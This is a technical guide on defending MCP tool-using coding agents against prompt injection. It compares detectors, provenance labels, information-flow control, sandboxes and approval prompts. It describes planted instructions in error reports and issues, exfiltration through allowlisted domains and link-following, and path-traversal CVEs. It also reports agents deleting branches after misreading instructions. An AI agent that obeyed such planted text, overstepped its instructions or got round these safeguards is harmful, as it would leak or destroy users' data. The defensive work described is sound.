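| Pipeline | 94.77% | 11.70% | 0.80% | 1.51% | 68.5% |
| Pipeline with Llama 3 | 94.77% | 11.70% | 42.28% | 4.73% | 38.6% |

"Flagged" means blocked or sent for review. The pipeline blocked almost nothing by itself, and it blocked a larger share of the benign texts than of the malicious ones. Its false alarm rate is 11.70% if texts sent for review count as alarms and 1.51% if only blocked texts do. A vendor could make the defence look excellent by quoting the 94.77%, which includes texts sent for review, next to the 1.51%, which excludes them.

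Adding Llama 3 turned 1,492 referrals into blocks, 49 of them on benign texts, but didn't change which texts were flagged. The model took about 2.5 seconds for each text it examined.

#### What changed on re-examination

The first version of the paper presented the separate rule engine's results as those of the whole system. The second version corrected that, but the audit found further errors in it.

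The documented blocking threshold blocked 24 of the first 48 texts and none of the remaining 4,952. Every later block in the pipeline without Llama 3 came from a component designed to check a server's output for leaked secrets. The software had mistakenly run it on the first 100 characters of the input. The component blocked 27 texts, 23 of them benign, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. The web team's error reports could easily contain the word "password" too.

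The test set was also too easy. About two thirds of the texts consisted of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitated a tool call. Four of the wrappers appeared only around malicious texts and the fifth only around benign ones. A rule that checked only for those four wrappers would have caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, beating the separate engine with its 93 patterns.

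On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline flagged 85.84% of the malicious ones and 21.13% of the benign ones. These figures are the best available estimate of its performance on new material, but they may still be optimistic because the developers used the same texts while building it.

This is one system, and few developers have published such a thorough account of their mistakes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared six other MCP defences and found that only three reported a usable false alarm rate. A team choosing a detector should ask how many harmless records it sends to a person, and test it on a few hundred of the team's own harmless records.

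### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 1 of the web team's 10,000 records a year is hostile, a detector that catches 95% of hostile records and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms a year and at most one correct alarm.

- Real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a year
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 a year
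- Share of alarms that are real: 0.95 ÷ 100.94 = 0.94%, or about 1 in 106

In CASCADE's test set, 70% of all the texts were malicious, as were almost 95% of the flagged ones. At the pipeline's rates for texts without wrappers, the web team would get about 2,113 false alarms a year, and only about 1 alarm in 2,460 would be real.

The better detector may still be worth having. It would raise about a hundred alarms a year, or one every two or three working days. At two minutes each, checking them would take just over three hours a year, compared with about 70 hours for CASCADE's alarms. The harder problem is that someone who has dismissed 105 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless record in 10,500.

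Blocking flagged records automatically would save the time spent reading them, but it would also keep about 100 legitimate bug reports and files a year from reaching the agent. The detector would still miss 5% of hostile records, and more if attackers tuned their text to evade it. The agent should therefore not follow instructions in a record just because the scan didn't flag it.

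## Recording where text came from and how far to trust it

An attacker can reword planted text until a detector misses it, but rewording doesn't change who wrote it. A text's provenance is the record of who wrote it, when, and which systems it passed through. A host with this record can limit the text's influence without evaluating its wording.

### Sender, author and changes on the way

| Question | What can settle it | Answer for error report 4812 |
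|---|---|---|
| Which server sent it? | The server's certificate, or a signed statement of its identity | The team's error tracker |
| Did it change after the server sent it? | An encrypted connection, or a signature on the message | No |
| Who wrote it? | The tracker's own records, if it keeps them | The site's software and an unknown visitor, or a stranger posing as both |

Suppose the tracker required visitors to log in and signed every report it returned. The host could then confirm that report 4812 came from the tracker unaltered, and the tracker could identify the account that submitted it. But the signature would be just as valid if the visitor had typed an instruction to copy the private repository's settings file, because it would show only that the tracker had delivered the visitor's words unchanged.

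A server's signature also covers only the last step in the text's path to the agent. In Zenity's attack, an integration copied a customer's email from Zendesk into Jira. A signature from Jira wouldn't have shown who sent the email or whether the integration had changed it.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a way to decide which MCP servers a host may use. Metere's company, Enclawed, already ships it. The server's operator publishes a signed file that states the server's identity and how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before the agent's first tool call, the host checks the signature against keys it already trusts and confirms that the key's owner is allowed to vouch for that level of sensitivity. It then lets the model call only the tools that the team has listed for that server. This would keep a fake error tracker away from the web team's agent. Metere says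 the method doesn't check the content sent over an approved connection, so the visitor's comment would still arrive through the real tracker.

### What server attestation achieved in an experiment

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured how well such checks work. They ran 847 attack scenarios on agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with five MCP servers. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools without MCP.

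They then added their own extension, AttestMCP. It gives servers certificates, authenticates each message and asks the user before data passes from one server to another. It also labels sampling requests, in which a server asks the host's model to generate text, with the server they came from. The table shows attack success rates:

| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
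| Instructions planted in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attacks that spread between servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling requests | n/a | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Planted resources are the attack closest to the web team's problem, and they had the highest success rate with the defence in place. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still succeeded to content the agent retrieved legitimately, and say the protocol can't solve this.

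A certificate doesn't change a planted sentence, so the fall from 47.8% to 18.4% probably owes more to the rule about passing data between servers. That rule costs completed tasks:

| Data flow between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only when the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks the user by default, but the 8.7% reported for it matches the setting that forbids all such flows. If the figure comes from that setting, the completion rate that goes with it is 61.8%. A team shouldn't expect to get both 8.7% and 87.4%. For the web team, the strict setting would stop the agent from using a report in the error tracker to fix code on the code-hosting server, which is most of the agent's job.

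The rates also depend on users reading each request carefully, and nobody tried to get around AttestMCP itself. Because the models are old, the differences between settings are more informative than the rates.

### What the present annotations leave out

Besides `priority` and `lastModified`, an MCP resource can have an `audience` annotation, which marks it as intended for the user, the model ("assistant") or both. A server might correctly label the visitor's comment with an audience of "assistant", a high priority and this morning's date. The host would still have no record that a visitor wrote the comment, or of whether the visitor or a staff member changed it this morning.

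The tool annotation closest to a statement of origin is `openWorldHint`, which indicates that a tool deals with external entities. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that "external" can mean outside the company's network or just outside the user's machine. The error tracker's developer could reasonably set the hint to false because the tool queries only the team's own database, even though the data in it comes from strangers.

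A team that runs both the server and the host can add what is missing through `_meta`, the field for extra information. For report 4812, the tracker's server could include this in its reply:

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/provenance": {
    "writer": "anyone",
    "written": "2026-10-05T09:41:00Z",
    "path": ["public error form", "error-tracker"],
    "sha256": "5d0b..."
  }
}
```

`writer` holds the least trusted class from the team's writer list, and `path` lists the systems the text passed through. The host should read these values only from `_meta`, so that a visitor can't gain trust by typing "writer: staff" into the comment. Off-the-shelf hosts will ignore the field because they aren't programmed to look for its name.

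### SEP-1913

SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would give such information a standard form. SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, lists the fields it would add to results:

- `sensitiveHint` for how sensitive the data is.
- `privateHint` for private data.
- `openWorldHint` for data from outside, now attached to the result as well as the tool.
- `maliciousActivityHint` for signs of an attack.
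- `attribution` for the data's sources.

A server could label each item separately in a mixed result, such as a list of search results. Requests would have annotations too, so the host could indicate to the next server what kind of data the session already contains.

Model Context Protocol (2026) summarises the rules for combining them. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes/no hint stays at yes once any result has set it, and attributions accumulate. For a session in which the web team's agent reads three records, that gives:

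| After reading | Sensitivity | Outside data | Private data | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 4812 | Low | Yes | No | Error tracker |
| The private settings file | High | Yes | Yes | Error tracker, private repository |
| A public README | High | Yes | Yes | All three sources |

Once the agent has read the settings file, the host has a record that the session contains both outside text and private data, and it can ask the developer before the agent publishes anything. The attribution is less helpful here because "error tracker" names the sender but not the visitor. Its usefulness depends on how precisely servers fill it in.

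Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed SEP-1913 as a draft on 20 April 2026. The interest group established by the charter can recommend changes but not make them, and others are responsible for most work on resource annotations. So even if the proposal succeeds, a report that a developer attaches through `resources/read` might not include the new fields.

#### If the server lies

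A dishonest server operator can put a false value in any annotation. When MCP's developers discussed the existing annotations, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it can't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers decided to call all the annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

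The objection holds for dishonest server operators, but the operator of the web team's error tracker has no reason to hide that it delivers strangers' text, and currently has no standard way to report it. A host can also accept from any server a label that marks text as outside data, but accept a label that marks text as safe only from servers the team has vetted. A wrong outside-data label makes the developer approve something unnecessarily, while a wrong safe label may lead the agent to obey a stranger.

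Annotations don't make the model itself any more resistant. They only give the host a reason to restrict what the agent does next.

### Checking the author before the agent reads

A host or server can also withhold text from the model based on who wrote it, as GitHub's MCP server does for public repositories in lockdown mode. On the remote server, the header `X-MCP-Lockdown: true` turns this mode on.

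If the agent requests an issue that an outsider opened, the server returns an error. If a staff member opened the issue and outsiders commented on it, the agent can read the issue, but the server removes the outsiders' comments. GitHub applies the same rules to pull requests and their reviews.

The Japanese IT company Classmethod tried the mode in August 2026 on a repository where its account wasn't a collaborator. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports that the server withheld an outsider's issue, but also one whose author probably had the right to change the code. In both cases, the error was that Classmethod's access token wasn't allowed to look up the author's permissions. The mode therefore withholds text when it can't check the author, which is safer than returning it. But the test didn't show whether the mode can distinguish trusted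 authors from outsiders, so the web team should try it with its own token on one staff issue and one outsider's issue.

GitHub's software for agent workflows has a finer scale, which GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits in the default branch |
| `approved` | Text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
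| `unapproved` | Text from contributors, including first-time ones |
| `none` | Text from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| `blocked` | Text from users the team has blocked |

The team sets a minimum integrity level for each workflow with `min-integrity`, and the software removes everything below it. An agent that tidies code can work at `merged`, but one that sorts incoming issues needs `unapproved` or lower, because outsiders write the bug reports.

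A maintainer can raise a single issue to `approved` with a label or, if the team has set this up, a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down from a maintainer overrides both. This suits the web team better than lockdown mode. An outsider can edit an issue after a maintainer has endorsed it, so the team should test whether the issue stays `approved` after an edit.

GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter can't stop leaks between repositories and would trust content from an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account. A less obvious problem is that the filter approves everything in private repositories. If a support worker pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the customer's words count as `approved`.

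### Marking origin inside the prompt

If the model has to read outside text, the host can mark which part came from outside. Spotlighting, a 2024 method by Hines and colleagues, does this by structuring the prompt or encoding the outside text so that it looks different from instructions. The web team's host could put each visitor's comment between two copies of a random string and tell the model to treat anything in between as data. The string should change every time, because a visitor who knew it could type it to make the comment seem to end early.

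Other developers have trained models to make the distinction themselves. StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data, and instruction hierarchy training teaches it to rank instructions by source. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) bypassed the two combined in 100% of attempts. Nasr and colleagues also bypassed 12 other defences of this general kind with similar ease.

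A plain rule in the system prompt did little better. Maloyan and Namiot told the models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, and the success rate of attacks that spread between servers fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. Origin marks also work only if the model follows the host's rule, though this experiment didn't test them.

Marking text in the prompt takes little effort and may stop careless attacks, so it's worth doing. The host shouldn't allow an action merely because the text is marked correctly.

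### Labels that follow the text

With label tracking, the host rather than the model decides whether an action is allowed. The host gives each text an integrity label, works out the label of everything the model derives from it, and checks that label before each action. This technique is part of information-flow control, a decades-old branch of computer security.

With two labels, let I(x) be 1 if text x is trusted and 0 if it isn't. When the model produces a text z after reading x₁ to xₙ, z gets the lowest label among them:

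I(z) = min(I(x₁), ..., I(xₙ))

Every input counts because nobody can reliably tell which ones influenced the model. Each action a has a minimum label m(a), and the host runs it without asking only if

I(session) ≥ m(a)

where the session's label is the lowest among all the texts in the model's context. If the action's arguments have labels of their own, those have to meet the minimum too.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a combined label. It puts untrusted above trusted, so its rule takes the upper label where the rule here takes the minimum, with the same result. A label can also be the set of people who could have written a text. The combined label is then the union of the sets, since any of those people may have influenced the outcome.

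Confidentiality can be tracked in a similar way, by recording who may read each text. A text derived from several sources may go only to people allowed to read all of them. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex may read both emails, so the agent can't send Marco a reply based on them unless Alex approves it.

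This second kind of label limits what the agent can leak, but it doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent. Microsoft applies both kinds to the 2025 attack through GitHub's server. It labels the stranger's issue untrusted and the private repository's content private, so a session that contains both may not post publicly without a check.

#### A session for the web team

Suppose the team requires a label of 1 for shell commands and 0 for reading files. A developer asks the agent to fix the day's errors:

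| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the session | Can `npm test` run without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer makes the request | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The host loads the approved AGENTS.md | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The agent reads report 4812 | 0 | 0 | No |
| The agent reads `profile.js` from the main branch | 1 | 0 | No |

A single visitor's comment makes every later shell command wait for the developer. Reading a trusted file afterwards doesn't change this, because the comment is still in the context. The label returns to 1 only in a new session without the report.

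This would happen almost every time. Outsiders can write to 35 of the team's 40 daily records, so if the agent read them in random order, the chance that the first two both came from staff would be 1.3%. Used this way, the labels would leave the developer approving about as many commands as if there were no labels and every command needed approval.

### Passing on only checked fields

The agent doesn't need the whole report to find the fault. For report 4812, the host could do the following:

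1. Store the full report where the agent can't read it.
2. Extract the file name, line number and error type with ordinary code, without a model.
3. Check that the file exists in the main branch, that it has such a line, and that the error type is on a fixed list.
4. Give the agent only these values, and drop the report if any check fails.

The agent then receives this:

```json
{
  "file": "profile.js",
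  "line": 212,
  "errorType": "TypeError"
}
```

The host labels the three values as trusted even though a stranger may have supplied them. Security researchers call this endorsement. The session stays at 1, and `npm test` can run without approval.

This is reasonable because the fields can hold so little. With 400 files of 1,000 lines each and 16 error types, there are 6.4 million possible combinations, or about 23 bits, which is less than three characters of plain text (24 bits). A stranger can still use the fields to send the agent to the wrong line, but can't fit instructions in them.

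The check against the main branch is essential because, if the host accepted any text as a file name, a stranger could submit a "file" whose name was a complete instruction.

Costa and colleagues generalise the idea by adding a value's type to its label. A yes/no answer carries less information than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text, so a policy can allow some types and refuse others. They also let a second model, which has no tools, read the untrusted text and answer in a fixed format. It could sort the visitor's comment into "frozen page", "wrong display" or "other". A planted instruction might fool this model, but at worst it would choose the wrong category.

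Some records don't fit into a few fields. If an issue asks for a new button next to the search box, the agent has to read the request to carry it out. In such cases, a developer can read the whole text and endorse it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, each of which needs a trusted action. Endorsing the email replaces ten separate approvals with one. But the developer becomes responsible for every word in it, so the host should show them the cleaned text.

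### CaMeL, FIDES and their successors

In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and FIDES (Costa et al., 2025), a planning model decides which tools to call without seeing untrusted text. The host stores that text in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without reading them. For instance, the planner can send three emails to a colleague using only the name of the variable that holds them. A separate, quarantined model extracts information from the text when the task requires it.

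CaMeL and FIDES differ in how they handle a planner that needs more information. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan can't depend on results that arrive while it runs. FIDES lets the planner read a variable's contents, but this lowers the session's label and restricts later actions.

#### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while the data they read contains planted instructions. FIDES stopped all of the benchmark's attacks when its policy checks were on. With policy checks off, some attacks succeeded against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables wasn't enough on its own.

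Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Compared with undefended agents, however, Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%. They consider that comparison unfair, because the undefended agent may do anything while the defended one gets no human approvals at all. They counted approvals instead, and built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA, whose planner knows the labels and policies and tries to avoid blocked actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

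| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

With the newer o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8).

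No attacks succeeded in these tests, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assume that the labels are correct and that a person asked to approve a malicious action would refuse. They also leave out attacks through tool descriptions, which they treat as trusted.

#### Tests on websites

The same team ran PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark with copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab, where attackers plant instructions in posts and issues. In 84 test cases per model, no attack worked and PRUDENTIA needed no approvals. Attackers diverted a basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site.

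The web team will probably find it harder to do without approvals, because an agent has to read an issue to fix the bug it describes. WASP's users only asked the agent to upvote or comment on a post, which it could do without reading anything a stranger had written.

#### Evidence from other successors

*ELBA* is a 2026 system that lets a subordinate agent use tools even after reading untrusted text, as long as the labels permit each call. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares ELBA with CaMeL on 105 attacks from AgentDojo's messaging tasks. Both resisted every attack with every model tested, even with policies turned off. This is encouraging for those models and designs, but it can't show whether the policies added any protection. Testing that would require attacks that succeed when the policies are off.

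Other research aims to keep labels from spreading further than necessary. When a model reads ten records and uses one, the minimum rule still counts the labels of the other nine. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs a tool call depends on and drops the labels of the rest. Under a policy like that of FIDES, the method blocked all 34 attack calls.

Thirty-four calls is a small test for a method that relaxes a strict rule. A method that let through 5% of such calls on average would still stop all 34 about one time in six.

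### Label tracking over MCP today

Microsoft has worked with GitHub to try this out over MCP. GitHub's MCP server adds labels to its tool results if the team sends the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels`. The labels do nothing by themselves; according to the server's code documentation on pkg.go.dev, a separate service enforces them.

GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, can enforce them for some of the GitHub server's tools. The feature is experimental, and the user must set `FIDES_IFC=true` to turn it on. It doesn't yet cover other MCP servers, such as the web team's error tracker. Microsoft also includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, for developers who build their own agents. For servers without labels, Microsoft offers an open-source gateway, where the team writes a labelling function for each tool and then writes or chooses a policy.

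GitHub's server labels files and issues only by whether their repository is public (untrusted) or private (trusted), so its labels are coarser than the team's writer list. The web team's repository is public, so an approved `README.md` would get the same label as a stranger's issue, and reading either through the server would lower the session's trust level. A team that turns the labels on should compare them with its own list and use a gateway to correct them where they differ.

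## Limiting what an agent may do after reading

Detectors miss some planted text and labels can be too coarse, so the web team should plan for a time when its agent follows a stranger's instructions. The harm then depends on what the agent can do.

Even a model that rarely obeys needs limits, because an attacker can keep trying. If each planted instruction works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

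1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1%, someone who sent 100 fake error reports would have a 63% chance of steering the agent at least once. The error tracker accepts reports from anyone, so sending 100 takes very little effort.

### Why a read-only server isn't enough

In Tenet's attack, Sentry's MCP server only returned data. The harm came from the agent's command line, which the host provided separately. A review of the server alone would have found no dangerous function to remove.

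The team therefore has to add up everything the agent can do in a session, whichever program makes it possible:

| Program | What it lets the agent do |
|---|---|
| Error tracker's server | Read error reports |
| Code-hosting server | Read the public and private repositories, open pull requests |
| Command line | Almost anything the developer can do on the machine, including sending data out |

An agent with a command line can also get around narrower limits. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an attack on Google's Antigravity editor in which a web page contained instructions for the agent to collect access keys. The editor's file-reading function was blocked from opening the file that held them, so the model printed the file with a terminal command. Similarly, a narrow token for the web team's code-hosting server gives little protection if the developer's own Git password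 is on the machine, where any command can use it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that anyone who combines tools from different makers must avoid giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once, because filters that catch 95% of attacks still let some through. MCP makes it easy to create this combination by accident, since users connect servers that nobody designed to work together. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove.

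Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session shouldn't run unsupervised. Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

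The difference matters most for harm that involves no outgoing data:

| What a stranger's text makes the agent do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Copy private settings into a public pull request | Covers it | A, B and C, so needs supervision |
| Delete the developer's unsaved work | Doesn't cover it | A and C, plus B if the machine counts as sensitive |
| Add a harmful line to a public project | Doesn't cover it | A and C, so allowed |
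| Give the developer false advice | Doesn't cover it | Allowed |

The trifecta concerns only theft, so it doesn't cover deleted files. Whether Meta's rule covers them depends on what counts as a sensitive system. The diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any two properties "Safe", which could reassure a team whose agent reads strangers' text and can delete files. Meta's own example of an agent with properties A and C runs in a test environment with nothing important to damage. The web team should count a system as sensitive if losing or altering its contents would cause harm, even if it holds no secrets.

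The rule also applies to one session at a time, but files outlast sessions. On Monday, a steered agent with no access to anything private could write an instruction into a project file. On Tuesday, an agent in a new session with access to the private repository could read that file and treat it as the team's own. The team should treat the file as a stranger's text until someone reviews it, as with files passed between workflow stages.

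Meta allows an agent to switch properties within a session, for example by browsing the web first and then turning off communication before it opens internal systems. But C also covers making changes. If the agent could still change those systems, an instruction planted in the web page could make it do so.

Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that agents inside the company deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and tried to change the structure of a production database. Meta says its rule doesn't cover such mistakes, but most of the following controls would limit them too.

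### What each control stops and costs

#### Narrow access scopes

A scope is a named permission attached to a login, such as reading reports or posting messages. For servers that use the OAuth login standard, Claude Code has a setting that fixes the scopes it requests, even if the server offers more. For the web team it might look like this, though each server chooses its own scope names:

```json
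{
  "mcpServers": {
    "error-tracker": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://errors.example.com/mcp",
      "oauth": { "scopes": "reports:read" }
    }
  }
}
```

A steered agent could then no longer delete reports through the server, but an agent working as intended couldn't mark them as resolved either. Anthropic says that Claude Code logs in again with the same scopes if a tool needs one outside the list, so the tool won't work until someone adds that scope.

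Scopes restrict the type of action but not its purpose. An agent that may post messages can post a bug summary or a password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about credentials in general, which may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

#### One repository per token

A fine-grained GitHub token covers only the repositories its owner selects. If the agent in Invariant's 2025 demonstration had been given a token for the public repository alone, it couldn't have read the victim's private repositories through GitHub's MCP server. Restricting tokens this way means the team has to create and renew more of them, and the agent can't follow a bug from one repository into another.

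#### Read-only database roles

A read-only role prevents changes regardless of what the model decides, because the database itself refuses them. It doesn't keep secrets from the model, which was the remaining problem in the Supabase case, so the role should also cover as few columns as possible. In PostgreSQL, a team could write:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, created_at, error_type)
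  ON error_reports TO agent_reader;
```

This role can read only the tables someone has given it access to, and the visitors' comments aren't among them. An agent that finds a wrong value in the database can report it, but a person has to correct it.

Anthropic's documentation has an example that connects to a production database as a user called `readonly`. The name itself doesn't restrict access, so anyone who copies the example needs to check what the database allows that user to do.

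#### Separate sessions for reading and acting

One session can read outsiders' text with no access to private data or a command line. It can then pass only checked fields, such as those from report 4812, to a second session that can act.

For most issues, a developer has to write the second session's task instead, which takes time and can lose details. Meta describes an alternative for a coding agent with access to internal systems, in which a filter removes text by untrusted authors and people restore what it wrongly removed.

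#### A sandbox

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. A coding agent's sandbox can be a container, an isolated environment that the team creates for one task and then deletes. If the container holds only a copy of the public repository, an agent steered by text it has read can delete every file there without destroying anyone's work.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox around the command line also doesn't restrict MCP servers running outside it, which still use their own tokens to act.

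Forbidding particular commands is easier but much weaker. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule in Claude Code matches the command as written. A rule against `curl`, a program for making web requests, wouldn't stop a Python script from making the same request. The sandbox's network limits apply however the command is worded.

#### A list of permitted network destinations

A sandbox can allow connections to named destinations only. This would stop a steered agent from sending data to an attacker's own server, but Willison has collected several cases in which the list let data out:

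- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, permitted connections to Anthropic's own programming interface. Researchers planted text containing their own access key for it, and the agent uploaded the user's files to their account.
- Antigravity's default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive.
- Salesforce allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data in the addresses of the images.

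A list of destinations doesn't control which account receives the data. The web team would have to permit its code-hosting site, where an attacker can easily open an account too. It is safer to give the container no network access and let the code-hosting server, which runs outside it, open pull requests with the team's own token. The agent then can't install new packages or look up documentation online.

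An agent can leak information even if it can only choose between fixed links. Claude's web-reading function wouldn't visit an address the model had made up, but it would follow links on pages it had already read. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Each click gave away one letter, or up to 4.7 bits. Anthropic has since stopped the function from following links on pages it has read.

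#### Approval of specific actions

The host can also ask the user for approval before an action runs. The prompt should show the exact command, where any data will go and whose account the agent will use. A prompt such as "Allow terminal access?" doesn't give the user enough information to pick out and refuse a harmful command among many safe ones.

Requiring approval preserves the most functionality, because the agent can still do everything with permission. But it takes up the developer's attention, and it only works if the developer reads the requests.

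### How carefully people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

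The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer at their own machine might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode. People who click quickly see more prompts, so they could account for part of the decline during sessions. Still, even at three times the 13.6% rate, testers would have missed more than half the commands.

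Auto mode caught 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers had refused 6 of the 116 it missed. Asking these testers to review everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

People seem to pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger, but disliking the approach still requires reading the plan. The web team would do better to ask for approval once, when the agent is about to open a pull request, than before every command.

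#### Whether an automated check can replace them

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the text that tools return, so instructions in a stranger's comment can't influence it directly. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the system missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

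Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about 2 successes in 2,160 if all three models faced every attempt. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the models themselves. The testers used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks adapted to the newer models might work more often.

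Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent evidence. He gives the example of a project whose instructions include fetching files with a helper package before running the tests. If the package is malicious, the command that runs it can still look like ordinary set-up. Tenet's attack also relied on a package, so this objection is realistic and a reason to keep the sandbox even with an automated check.

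### When the boundary itself fails

#### The official Git server

`mcp-server-git`, the official MCP server for Git, has a `--repository` option meant to restrict it to one repository. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that each call contained a path supplied by the model, which the server never compared with the configured one. Text planted in a README or an issue could therefore steer an agent into other repositories on the machine. The security company found three flaws:

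- CVE-2025-68145: the server didn't enforce the configured repository.
- CVE-2025-68143: the `git_init` tool could turn any folder into a repository, including one that held login keys. The agent could then use other Git tools to read the folder's files into the model's context.
- CVE-2025-68144: `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed text from the model straight to Git. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), Git could interpret that text as an option and overwrite a file of the attacker's choice.

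The output that replaced the file was usually empty, so an attacker could destroy data without receiving any. Cyata found a way to run code when the agent could also write files, through another server or the host. A team that reviewed the Git server and the file server separately might easily have missed this.

Cyata first reported the missing check on 24 June 2025, but Anthropic didn't initially accept the report, and the fix came on 17 December. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server now resolves both paths, including any symbolic links, and checks that the requested one lies inside the permitted repository. Official notices give the corrected version as 2025.12.17, while Cyata and The Hacker News (2026) give 2025.12.18, so 2025.12.18 or later is the safer choice.

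In the meantime, running the Git server under an account that can open only one folder would have added a second boundary. The operating system would have blocked access to everything outside that folder, regardless of any bugs in the server.

#### A project server approved once

A repository can contain a `.mcp.json` file, which lists the project's MCP servers and the commands that start them. Claude Code asks the developer to approve these servers. But according to felixbillieres, a security researcher's blog, Claude Code stored only the name of an approved server, so if someone later changed the command behind that name, it ran the new command without asking again.

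In August 2026, Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* described how an outsider's pull request could exploit the fact that a developer had already trusted a folder. The pull request's branch adds a server to `.mcp.json`. When the developer checks out the branch and starts Claude Code, the server's command runs with the developer's permissions, possibly before the developer has asked the agent to do anything (The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude Code RCE Flaw Can Turn Pull Requests Into an Attack*).

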